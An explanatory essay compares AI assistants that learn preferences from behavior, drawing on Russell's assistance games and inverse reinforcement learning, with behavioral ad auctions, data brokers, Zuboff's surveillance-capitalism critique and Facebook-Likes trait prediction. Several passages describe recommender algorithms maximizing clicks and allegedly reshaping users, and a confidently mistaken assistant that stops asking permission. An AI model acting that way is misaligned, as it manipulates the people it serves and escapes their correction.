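# Behavioral advertising and engagement-ranked feeds as precedents for AI assistants that learn preferences by watching people

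## Learning what people want by watching what they do

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as clicks, purchases, words or answers to questions. Advertising networks and recommender systems have done it commercially for more than two decades. In behavioral advertising, a company uses records of a person's past behavior, often across many sites and apps, to choose which ads to show them. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the next video on YouTube or the posts in a Facebook feed. Both rely much more on what people do than on what they say they want.

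AI assistants have begun to learn about their users in a similar way, from conversations, files and, in some products, whatever is on the screen. The best-known theoretical case for letting them do so comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Ad networks and feeds are relevant to that case because they have already tried something like it on billions of people.

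### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) criticizes how engineers normally build AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective that it pursues whether or not the objective captures what anybody wanted. He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, and it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

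"Preferences" has a very broad meaning here. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might go on to lead, and then saying which life is better. Preferences include anything that would affect that choice, from pizza toppings to the state of the world in the distant future.

The third principle ties the word "preference" to something a machine can observe. If a supposed preference would make no difference to any choice a person makes, real or hypothetical, Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that the preference exists. The principle also explains how the machine becomes useful, since it could not help people without information about what they want, and their choices provide some. Russell allows that the relation between choosing and wanting may be "very complicated", and most of the difficulty lies in that relation.

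### Why the theory favors watching widely

Each choice a machine sees makes some explanations of what a person wants more likely and others less likely. A machine that sees more choices should therefore end up less uncertain, so the theory gives it a reason to observe as widely as it can. Russell sees the abundance of data as a reason for optimism. Billions of machines can observe people through cameras, keyboards and touch screens, subject, he adds, to privacy constraints. Books, films and broadcasts record people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Even an empty house is informative, because people have a reason for where they put things, such as a vase in the middle of a table.

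Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with what the person wants. They write that people "leak" information about their wants all the time. A neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody cared enough to line them up. A person who hits the off switch in a panic has told the robot that whatever it was about to do was very bad. An advertising company would also find this kind of behavior worth recording.

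Speech counts as behavior too. In one of Russell's examples, a woman named Harriet is at a gas station in the desert and sends her robot to fetch coffee. The station has none, and a robot that took her literally would travel two hundred miles to the nearest town and back. Russell would have the robot treat the request as evidence. Harriet probably likes coffee and probably believes there is some nearby at a reasonable price, but she may just need perking up and be as happy with a Coca-Cola. Under the third principle, a machine can therefore ask people questions as well as watch them, and treat their answers as more behavior to learn from.

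### Revealed and stated preference

Revealed preference is the assumption that what a person chooses shows what that person wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If someone takes tea when coffee is also on offer, the economist records a preference for tea without having to ask. But people have limited time and knowledge, and they make mistakes, so their choices may not show what they want. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can sway them.

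Recommender systems rely heavily on revealed preference. Franklin and colleagues report that developers have widely abandoned systems that draw on users' ratings, because those systems were worse at predicting what users would do. Predicting behavior is an odd test if the aim is to learn what people want, because past clicks would tend to predict the next click better than opinions do even if every user regretted every click.

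### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward signal and learns the behavior that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behavior to the goals that would explain it. Russell came to the idea in the late 1990s, when he and two colleagues wanted to model how flies and cockroaches move. They knew how the insects moved but not what they were optimizing.

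Russell gives the example of a robot trying to learn whether Harriet prefers aisle seats. The airline assigns her a window seat, and she accepts it without opening the seat map, though she probably noticed the assignment and was probably in no hurry. This raises the robot's estimate of the chance that she is indifferent or likes window seats. The method's most striking success was in model-helicopter aerobatics, where Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel used it to work out the maneuvers that expert pilots were aiming at. The resulting software flew them better than the pilots, who react slowly and keep making small errors.

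The method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But a surgeon with a student in the room explains what she is doing, points out mistakes to avoid and describes what she would do in an emergency. To address this, Russell proposes the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine is meant to serve a person's goals but is uncertain what they are. It learns from what the person does, and accounts for the possibility that the person is trying to teach it.

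A toy version involves paperclips and staples. Harriet makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. Robbie the robot, whose only goal is to satisfy Harriet's preferences, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But if she does that in front of Robbie, it will make 90 more staples, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie will make 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. So she makes one of each to signal that Robbie should do the same. A machine that assumed she was acting as if alone would wrongly infer that she valued the two equally. The signal works only because Harriet knows that Robbie is watching and how it will interpret her choice, whereas people whom an ad network tracks around the web often know neither.

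A second game shows why such a machine would ask permission. Robbie, now a personal assistant, could book Harriet an expensive hotel. As far as it knows, the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth +10 on average. If Robbie explains the plan first and lets her veto it, there is a 40% chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she allows it, which is worth +30 on average. Asking first is therefore worth +18 on average. The gain comes entirely from Robbie's uncertainty, so a robot already sure of Harriet's answer would gain nothing by asking.

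### One tap at midnight

A small example with invented numbers shows how the inference runs and where it can go wrong. An assistant on a phone sees its user open a news app at midnight. It considers two explanations: the user likes to read the news late, or the user sleeps badly and reaches for the phone. It starts with even odds. Before the tap can teach it anything, it needs a guess at how often each sort of person would open the app at that hour. Say its designers guess 60% of nights for the late reader and 20% for the bad sleeper. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the matching guess and rescales:

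P(wants news | tap) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

Suppose the assistant watches for ten nights and the user opens the app on six of them. Each night with an opening multiplies the odds in favor of "wants news" by three (0.6 / 0.2), and each night without one halves them (0.4 / 0.8). The final odds are 3⁶ / 2⁴, or about 46 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

Other designers might assume that people who want the news have read it by dinner time, and that most midnight readers cannot sleep. They would swap the two guesses, and their assistant would draw the opposite conclusion from the same taps.

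| | Designers expect late readers to be keen on news | Designers expect late readers to be sleepless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the app, if the user wants news | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of opening the app, if the user cannot sleep | 20% | 60% |
| Belief in "wants news" after one tap | 75% | 25% |
| Belief in "wants news" after ten nights, six taps | 98% | 2% |

More nights of the same kind will not show which team is right. One team expects a keen reader to produce a rate of exactly six in ten, and the other expects the same rate from an insomniac, so the data fit each assistant's assumptions perfectly. A thousand nights at that rate would only make both assistants more confident.

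Research systems usually take such guesses from a formula. In the common one, which Jeon and colleagues use, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). The reward is how good the option is by that person's own standards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at zero, choices are random and the machine can learn nothing from them. With a very large β, the machine treats every choice as the best one available. The formula also requires a list of the options the person had. If the list contains "read the news" and "go to sleep", a tap at midnight looks like a preference for news over sleep, even if the person has insomnia and couldn't have slept. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that has to guess the options may guess wrong and draw worse conclusions.

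The problem is general. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational that person is from observation alone. Learning both also requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Russell accepts that a machine cannot assume people are rational. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against the program AlphaGo, it would have been silly to infer that he wanted to lose. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell called the gap between the theory's idealized human and actual humans probably the hardest conceptual part of his research program.

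Some critics think the gap counts against the whole design. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a generally admiring review, a researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's center objects that the approach needs a series of components, including the model of human error, to be "right enough", and may fail badly if one is not. The reviewer would rather have a machine take whichever action it predicts a person would rate highest after long thought. Commenters replied that somebody would then have to specify what long thought means, which is not obviously easier.

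Evidence of a different kind does help. Suppose the assistant from the table's first column asks why the user is up, and the user says, "I couldn't sleep." Say that 90% of bad sleepers would answer that way and 5% of keen readers would. The answer then cuts the odds for "wants news" by a factor of 18. If the assistant asks after the first tap, its belief drops from 75% to 14%. If it asks only after ten nights of watching, its belief drops from 98% to 72%, and it goes on thinking that its user probably wants the news. By the logic of the hotel booking, it would also have had little reason to ask by then. (The 90% and the 5% are assumptions too, about how honestly people answer.)

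### The feeds as Russell's own warning

Russell treats social media's content-selection algorithms as a warning rather than an early success for learning from behavior, both in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* and in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He blames the fixed objective that designers gave the algorithms, which was to maximize clicks. In his view, the algorithms learned to make users more predictable, but that claim needs separate evidence.

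On this account, the feeds break the first two principles and keep a version of the third. They learn from behavior on an enormous scale, but they do it to raise a number the company chose, and they have no built-in uncertainty about whether that number is the right one. A defender of Russell's program could fairly say that these are not failures of his method, but the defense is weaker than it looks, because Russell himself shows that a machine whose starting beliefs exclude the truth can grow steadily more certain of something false. If Robbie assumes that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and she values them at 12, it will settle on 25. Russell writes that Robbie then comes to resemble the old machines with fixed objectives, because it stops asking permission and has the wrong goal. The assistant that is 98% sure about the midnight news is getting close to the same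 state.

How much we can learn about assistants from the history of ads and feeds therefore depends on the details of each case, which we can identify by asking five questions.

1. What did the system observe? A tap at midnight is much thinner evidence than a tap plus an answer.
2. What did it infer? "Will open the app again tomorrow" is a safer conclusion than "wants news".
3. How did anyone check the inference? A correct forecast of the next tap would have vindicated both teams of designers.
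4. Whom did it serve? A company that sells ads beside the news profits from the tap whichever explanation is true.
5. How did people respond once they knew? They might turn the tracking off, change what they do because something is watching, or carry on as before, and a system that learns from behavior will read each of these as further evidence of what they want.

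## Behavioral advertising: how tracked behavior becomes a prediction for sale

Most ads on websites and in apps are sold in an auction that runs while the page loads. Advertisers bid for a single view by one person, and each bid depends on what tracking records suggest that person will do. Because the bids put a price on these inferred preferences, researchers can measure fairly well how much the records are worth and to whom.

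### One page view, step by step

Suppose a woman looks at walking boots on a shop's website on Monday and leaves without buying them. On Tuesday she opens a news article and sees an ad for the same boots beside it.

The shop's page contains a pixel, which is a few lines of code supplied by an advertising company. When the page loads, the pixel sends that company a record of the visit and an identifier. In a browser, the company usually stores the identifier in a cookie, a small file it can often read again on other sites that carry its code. In phone apps, a software development kit (SDK) does the pixel's job, and the phone's operating system can supply an advertising ID that is the same in every app, although iPhone apps now have to ask the user's permission first.

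Each company sets its own cookies, so each identifies the woman's browser by a different number. Two companies can combine their records by having one company's code make the browser send that company's number to the other's server. The second company stores that number next to its own. If she has given the same email address to several sites, companies can also use the address to connect her laptop with her phone. They usually scramble the address first, but the same address always produces the same scrambled result, so they can still match it.

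Data brokers gather such records into profiles and add labels. A broker might label someone female because they visited beauty sites, or guess their age from visits to retirement sites (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*). Advertisers then buy access to everyone with a given label, such as "sports interested".

On Tuesday, the news site has an empty space beside its article. Its software sends an ad exchange a bid request, which describes the space and the person about to see it. A notice in the Federal Register, *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), lists what one data broker collected from such requests: the phone's advertising ID, the time and, if the owner had location sharing on, a precise location. The exchange sends the request to many potential bidders at once.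 Most advertisers leave the bidding to a demand-side platform, which holds their instructions, looks up the person's identifier in its records and submits a bid. The highest bidder's ad appears. In a guide to these auctions, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, point out that the process takes milliseconds, which makes it hard to grasp how much data changes hands or how many companies receive it.

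If the woman then buys the boots, the shop's pixel sends the platform a record of the sale. The platform can use this record both to judge whether the ad worked and to train a model of who buys. It can then show the ad to new people the model rates as likely to buy, record which of them do, and train the model again.

Browsers and blocking software can stop a pixel. With server-side tracking, the shop's own computer sends the record of the sale straight to the ad platform, often with a scrambled email address for matching. The record doesn't pass through the customer's browser, so she can't see or block it there. Meta's tool for this is the Conversions API. ConductAtlas's *Off-Platform Tracking via Meta Business Tools* lists it alongside the pixel as a way Meta receives data from other companies' sites and apps.

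She might also have seen the ad without ever looking at boots. A shop can give a platform a list of its customers and ask for a lookalike audience of other people who resemble them. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, one person buys a pair of shoes, Facebook's algorithm rates a second person as similar, and the second person gets an ad for the shoes. The evidence about what someone wants comes partly from what other people did, and she could not remove that evidence by hiding her own visits to shoe shops.

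### What a bid predicts

A simple version of the calculation behind a bid is:

bid = P(click) × P(purchase given click) × value of a purchase

The last term is what a sale is worth to the advertiser. In an invented example, 0.2% of people who see an ad click on it, 5% of those who click buy, and each sale earns the shop $40. Each view is then worth 0.002 × 0.05 × $40 = $0.004, or $4 per thousand views. If browsing history shows that a particular person is three times as likely to click, and nothing else changes, the bid rises to $12 per thousand.

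Even when such views sell at the higher price, 99.4% produce no click, and only three in 10,000 lead to a sale. The advertiser can still make money while being wrong about almost every individual, because the gains average out over millions of views. An assistant acting for one person can't average over millions of views, so it would be useless if it relied on evidence this weak.

The formula predicts a response to an ad. It has no term for whether the purchase serves the person, such as whether she needed boots, whether these fit, or whether another shop sold them for less. It can favor the worse offer. Suppose two shops each buy the same boots for $60, and one sells them for $80 and the other for $100. If people respond equally to both ads, the cheaper shop can afford to bid $2 per thousand views and the more expensive shop $4. The more expensive shop wins the ad space unless its price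 drives away more than half of its buyers.

Uncertainty also leads to different behavior here than in Russell's assistance game, where Robbie the robot, unsure whether Harriet wanted the expensive hotel, gained by asking her. A bidder that is unsure whether somebody wants boots can just bid less. Each mistake costs the bidder a fraction of a cent, and someone else pays for a bad purchase.

### How accurate the profiles are

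An advertiser that buys a label usually can't see how the broker arrived at it. Neumann and colleagues tested the labels by comparing them with what people had said about themselves. They matched cookies from a data management platform, which connects advertisers with many brokers, to members of a survey panel who had reported their age and gender and, in many cases, their interests. Across all their tests, they checked more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers.

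| Label sold by brokers | Profiles that matched, on average | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

On average, an advertiser trying to reach men would have done better without the brokers' data. Shared devices explain part of the inaccuracy. In households with children, 37.2% of the profiles labeled male belonged to men. In households without children, the figure was 51.4%, still about what random guessing would achieve.

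The interest labels look much better, partly because the test was easy. Anyone who said they wished to travel at least once, for business or leisure, counted as interested in travel. The chance figures for interests are also rough. For travel, the researchers used the share of Australians who hold a passport.

The same team also tested a whole campaign. They asked six demand-side platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54, and let each platform choose its own data and websites. On average, 59% of the views reached the right group (range 40% to 72%), more than twice the 26.5% expected by chance. The researchers could only speculate about why the campaign was so much more accurate than the brokers' labels. For ordinary banner ads, targeting raised the total price by 151% but improved the hit rate by only 123%, so an advertiser would have reached more of the intended men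 per dollar by buying untargeted space. For video ads, where the space costs more, targeting raised the total price by only 58% and paid for itself.

These tests took place in 2016, and brokers may have improved since, but a later study had similar results. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the 'right' customers?*, Neumann and Tucker looked at ads meant for people who make IT purchasing decisions. Demographic data that a company had collected itself, or the content of the page, worked better than the brokers' segments.

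### What purchase records are worth

Large platforms depend less on labels like these. Meta doesn't need to know whether a user is a man if it can predict whether that user will buy, and it has a great many recorded purchases to learn from.

Counting the purchases that follow an ad exaggerates its effect, since some buyers would have bought anyway. Suppose the woman who looked at the boots has a 5% chance of buying them without an ad and 5.1% with one, while an ad raises a stranger's chance from 0.01% to 0.2%. A system that looks for likely buyers will rank the woman far higher, although the ad raises the stranger's chance by nearly twice as much.

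Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, dealt with this by withholding ads at random. Their experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram who had all asked Meta to find people likely to buy. For a small part of each campaign, the researchers had Meta look for people likely to click instead, as if it had no reports of purchases from the advertisers' sites. Under both methods, they withheld the ad from some of the people due to see it and showed them the ad that came second in the auction. They then compared purchases between people who got the ad and people who did not to measure how many customers the ad had won.

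The median cost of winning one extra customer was $38.16 with purchase data and $49.93 without it, an increase of 31%. Small advertisers lost more than large ones. Ads aimed with purchase data also won more long-term customers per dollar, measured by who was still buying six months later. In slides from 2023, Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that a long-term customer cost 16% more without the data.

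The result is strong evidence that the data is valuable to advertisers, but the experiment tested something narrower than advertising with and without tracking. According to the slides, Meta's models kept the same inputs, and only the outcome they had to predict changed. The 31% therefore measures what advertisers lose when a system optimizes for clicks but they want sales. Clicks are evidently not a very good proxy for sales. Advertisers could correct for that because a sale leaves a record, but tracking pixels don't record whether a customer is still glad of the purchase a year later.

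The figure covers only campaigns that met Meta's recommended minimum of 50 purchases a week, which excluded a large share of those in the experiment, according to an earlier draft by Wernerfelt and colleagues (2022). It also holds the rest of the market constant, so it doesn't show what would happen if every advertiser lost the data at once and prices adjusted. Two of the four authors worked at Meta. Wernerfelt and colleagues say their results do not settle whether the data makes society better off.

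### Whether buyers come out ahead

People click more on targeted ads, and the industry takes this as a sign that the ads are useful to them. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2024) tested usefulness more directly, in two experiments with almost 500 participants each. Participants browsed randomly chosen websites on their own computers and sent in the addresses behind the ads they saw. Research assistants then searched Google for competing products. A week later, each participant rated products from their own ads, from the searches, and from ads that had targeted other people, all in random order.

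Jiang's *Discussion: "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, a commentary on the experiments, reports that the targeted products were more expensive than those in search results, by 8.5% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. Sellers with an F rating for quality also appeared significantly more often in the ads. The researchers estimated that participants would have been better off with the targeted products than with the random ones, but better off still with what they could have found by searching.

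In the first experiment, participants found targeted products more relevant than random ones. In the second, that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for what people had already searched for. The ad systems had correctly identified people's interests, but only after people had searched for those things themselves, so the ads probably saved them little searching. The results apply to display ads in Chrome on desktop computers, and ads on phones or social media might do better.

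A customer may also trust an ad more because it seems to be meant for her. Ning, Shin and Yu (2022), in *Targeted Advertising as an Implicit Recommendation and Personal Data Opt-Out*, use a mathematical model to show how advertisers can exploit this trust. People who are unsure what they like treat a targeted ad as a sign that the algorithm predicts the product will suit them. They give that prediction more weight when targeting is more accurate, which increases what an advertiser can gain by exploiting it. In the model, greater accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the customer benefits.

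Two field experiments studied ads in general, targeted or not, with different results. Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2023), in *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, had some people install an ad blocker and others remove theirs. Those who installed one reported fewer regrets about purchases, and those who removed one became less satisfied with their recent purchases. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used a nine-year Facebook experiment in which a random group of users saw no ads in their feeds. They measured how much money 53,083 users would want to give up Facebook, and found no significant difference between people with and without ads. In a 2024 version, they report a typical value of about $32 a month and say they could have detected a difference of about $3.

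Either people don't mind the ads much, or the annoyance and the usefulness roughly cancel out. The second experiment is far larger, but it measures how much people value Facebook, and someone who overpaid for boots after seeing an ad there might value Facebook as much as before. Acquisti co-wrote both the ad-blocker experiment and the price comparison, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose that several of them worked for Meta. More evidence from people outside both groups would help.

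### The case for targeted ads

Defenders of behavioral advertising can fairly argue that it helps small firms. A company that makes an unusual product has few potential customers and can't afford to show ads to everyone to find them. The Meta experiment suggests that small advertisers would suffer most without purchase data. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues, who criticize the ads on other grounds, also found that a few large sellers dominated search results, and they suggest that display ads help small sellers reach customers despite this. Consumers may also discover products through these ads. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Online Consumer Behavior* estimates from ad-blocker users' spending that ad blockers reduce online spending by about $14.2 billion a year. It is unclear how much of that lost spending people would have valued and how much they would have regretted.

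The other main defense is that ads pay for free services, and they do. Advertising brings in about 78% of Google's revenue and 97% of Facebook's, according to *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026). But a site can also sell contextual ads, which match the page instead of the person, such as ads for boots beside an article about hiking. The paper collects estimates of how much tracking adds to publishers' revenue, and they vary widely. One study found that users who had opted out of behavioral ads brought in 52% less revenue than comparable users who had not. A Google test that switched off cookies for randomly chosen users also found a 52% drop. An analysis of 42 million ad views put the loss at 24%, and a study of one large media company found that cookies raised revenue by as little as 4%.

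Google's test did not account for publishers' ability to sell the same space elsewhere, so 52% is probably too high. All these studies also compare tracked and untracked users in a market where advertisers can choose between them. If advertisers could track nobody, some of the money would presumably move back to contextual ads, and no experiment so far shows how much. There is some evidence that restricting tracking reduces free content. After the FTC required YouTube to stop behavioral tracking on videos made for children, the affected channels posted fewer videos. But a study of European and American news sites found no significant effect of the EU's privacy law on how much new content the European sites produced.

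Publishers also share the extra revenue with the companies in the middle. The US Justice Department alleged in its lawsuit over Google's advertising business that Google kept on average more than 30% of the money passing through its advertising products. The department won the case in April 2025. The Guardian audited its own automated ads and concluded that it was receiving 30 pence of every pound advertisers spent on them.

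### Why the data piles up

More data does not always make predictions much better. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2024), the study of 42 million ad views, found that most of the value of tracking came from having a user ID at all. A person's browsing history, which most users consider intrusive, added only a little, so the tripled bid in the boot example was on the high side. Companies still collect browsing histories, for reasons that make sense from their point of view.

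Over enough views, even a small increase in bids makes a signal worth keeping. A signal that raises the average bid by 1%, from $4 to $4.04 per thousand views, brings in an extra $40,000 over a billion views and costs very little to store. Companies also can't tell in advance which signals will be useful, so keeping everything is safer.

Competition also pushes sellers to buy data. Suppose that half of an article's readers are worth $8 per thousand views to a seller of boots and the other half nothing. A seller who can't tell them apart bids the average, $4. A rival with better data bids slightly more than $4 for the good half and nothing for the rest. The first seller wins only the worthless views, at $4 per thousand. It has to buy data too, even if both sellers would have been happier when neither had any. Moradi and colleagues suspect that merchants are caught in a prisoner's dilemma of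 this kind, where each spends on targeting mainly because the others do.

The people whose data is collected bear the harm when something goes wrong. Economists cited by Moradi and colleagues argue that this is why firms collect too much data, since the firms gain from it but don't bear the loss of privacy. People rarely push back against harms they can't see, and these harms are "diffuse, slow to surface, and are rarely felt consciously," according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising*. The next section covers Shoshana Zuboff's theory that the whole business depends on this surplus of data.

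The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, the broker in the Federal Register notice, kept the data in bid requests even when it lost the auction, so it could learn where people were without ever showing them an ad. AdExchanger's *Reflecting On The FTC's Latest Settlements With Sellers Of Sensitive Location Data* notes that exchanges forbid bidders to resell such data, but the rule evidently did not stop the trade. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports the FTC's claim that 60% of the company's location data between 2018 and June 2020 came from ad exchanges. One client allegedly used Mobilewalla's services to draw virtual boundaries around nurses' homes and certain healthcare centers, so that it could hire the nurses away for a competitor. Claims Journal's *FTC Settles With Data Brokers That Sold Political, Pregnancy Info* (2024) reports that Mobilewalla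 disputed many of the allegations when it settled. The FTC's final order bars the company from collecting data from ad auctions for any purpose other than taking part in them.

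## The surveillance capitalism critique and the Cambridge Analytica case

The best-known account of why companies collect so much behavioral data comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. She calls the system surveillance capitalism, and she developed the idea in a 2015 paper and then in a book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Some of her claims concern how companies get the data, and others concern what they can do with it. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile American voters, is a useful test of the second kind of claim, because Zuboff regards the firm's methods as standard in the industry and a regulator later searched its computers.

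### How experience becomes a product

Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* starts with Google. In its early years, the company used logs of people's searches to improve its search engine, so the people who produced the data benefited from it. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and in 2001 Google began using the same logs to predict which ads people would click. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

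In her theory, users only supply the raw material, which is their private experience. Companies record this experience as data, use some of the data to improve the service, and turn the surplus into predictions of what people will do. They sell the predictions to other businesses in what she calls behavioral futures markets, of which the ad auction is the main example.

Competition then pushes companies to make better predictions. They gather more data, then more varied data, from cars, homes, voices and faces. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. One of Zuboff's examples is a "buy" button timed to appear on a phone as the owner's endorphins rise at the end of a run. Another is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which shops and restaurants paid for the game to lead players to their doors.

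The last step makes commercial sense. A company paid per click gains as much from making a click more likely as from finding someone already likely to click. But sales figures alone can't verify it, because they include buyers who, like the woman looking at walking boots, might have bought without the ad.

### Consent, power and behavior modification

Zuboff conflates three claims that need different evidence. One is that companies take data without real consent. She argues that privacy policies don't solve this because nobody could read them all. She cites two University of London scholars who studied the Nest thermostat and the devices and apps that connect to it, and concluded that the buyer of a single thermostat would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

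In *Big other* (2015), Zuboff argues against Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who wrote that Google should know what you want and tell you before you ask. He thought people would share private information with a digital assistant, as they do with a doctor or lawyer, because they get something in return. Zuboff replies that doctors and lawyers answer to professional bodies and to the law, while Google had little comparable oversight. She also cites a Pew survey in which 55% of American adults were willing to share some information in return for free services, and 91% agreed that consumers had lost control of their data. These answers are compatible because people can agree to share information without knowing the terms.

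Zuboff's claim about power is that companies know far more about their users than users know about the companies, and that they don't depend on those users as older firms did. General Motors needed millions of people to buy its cars and was the world's largest private employer in 1953. Google had about 48,000 employees when she wrote the paper, and its paying customers were advertisers. She slightly overstates how little such companies depend on users, because an ad company with no users has nothing to sell. It needs them to keep coming back, but that is a weaker check than needing them to be satisfied enough to pay.

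The most dramatic of Zuboff's three claims is about behavior modification. "It is no longer enough to automate information flows about us," she writes; "the goal now is to automate us." This is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the other two were true. Much of her support for it comes from people in the business describing their own work. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that the technology can make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people." Five percent would be an enormous effect compared with those in the experiments below.

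### What Facebook Likes reveal

The science behind Cambridge Analytica's pitch came from psychologists who had shown that Facebook Likes reveal a good deal about a person. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had installed the Facebook app myPersonality and shared their Likes and profiles. Many also took personality tests or answered surveys. The researchers made a table of who had liked what, compressed its 55,814 columns into 100 summary scores per person, and fitted standard regression models to predict each trait from those scores. They tested the models on people whose data they had left out of the fitting.

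| What the model had to tell apart | Accuracy score (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Users whose parents did and did not separate before the user turned 21 | 60% |

These scores use a measure called the AUC, for "area under the curve". The 88% means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model will rate the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. This is different from the share of men the model classified correctly.

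In practice, the model would not be given pairs of one gay man and one straight man, and the two groups differ greatly in size. The researchers counted 4.3% of the men as gay, based on the "Interested in" field of their profiles. At that rate, 10,000 men would include 430 gay men and 9,570 straight men. Suppose the model's ratings in each group follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 88%, a cutoff could then identify 80% of the gay men while wrongly flagging 20% of the straight men. The model would flag 344 gay men and 1,914 straight men, so only 15% of those flagged would be gay. A stricter cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the straight men would identify about a quarter of the gay men, and about half of those flagged would be gay.

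An advertiser could happily use either list, since even the 15% is more than three times the share in the whole group.

Personality was harder to predict. For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to new experiences, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for about 16% of the differences between people. The openness prediction was nearly as good as giving people the questionnaire again, since two attempts by the same person correlate at only 0.50. That reflects both how informative the Likes were and how unreliable the 20-question test was. Later work, which also used a questionnaire as the standard of truth, found that a computer with 300 Likes could judge personality better than a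 spouse. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites this result as a reason for concern.

Many of the informative Likes looked innocuous. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, although nobody could say why. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as Likes for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Users who avoided the obvious pages could therefore still reveal their orientation through other Likes. Once volunteers have supplied the questionnaire answers to train such a model, anyone who has other people's Likes can apply it to them without asking.

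### Ads matched to personality

An advertiser who knows that someone is introverted still has to guess what that person wants, by assuming that introverts respond better to a certain kind of message. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption in three Facebook ad campaigns. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers used single Likes as proxies, treating people who liked "Stargate" as introverts, for example, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

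The largest campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and some for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Ads that matched the audience's personality led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, and mismatched ads to about 10. The paper's headline figure of up to 50% more purchases is accurate, but the difference is one extra sale for every 19,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks.

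Matching ads in this way can still be well worth paying for from the retailer's point of view, even though it changes almost nobody's behavior. Matched ads returned a profit of just over 400% of what they cost, compared with 219% and 300% for the two mismatched combinations.

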